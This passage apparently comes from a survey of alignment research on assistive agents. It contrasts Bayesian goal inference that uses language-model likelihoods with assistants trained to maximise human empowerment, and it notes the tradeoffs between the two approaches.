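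An assistant can also use a language model only to estimate the likelihood, while a separate program maintains the belief. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues took this approach in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024). For each goal and plan the human might have, a language model estimates how probable the human's words would be under that plan. The assistant then uses Bayes' theorem to combine this estimate with evidence from the human's actions. This lets the assistant use what the person is doing to interpret an ambiguous request, but the method relies on a short list of possible goals.

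Other researchers avoid the belief about $\theta$. They train an assistant to increase the human's empowerment, which is roughly how much the human's actions can influence what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defends this approach by arguing that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to serious harm, and it extends earlier measures of empowerment from one step to many. According to *AvE* (2020), inferring the goal works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct, while empowerment works better when the list is long or wrong. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists a project by Ellis, Myers and colleagues that applies the idea to language models. Such an assistant could clear the ground or fetch blocks for a builder, but it would have no reason to finish the roof in the builder's style, because it has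 no estimate of which roof the builder wants.
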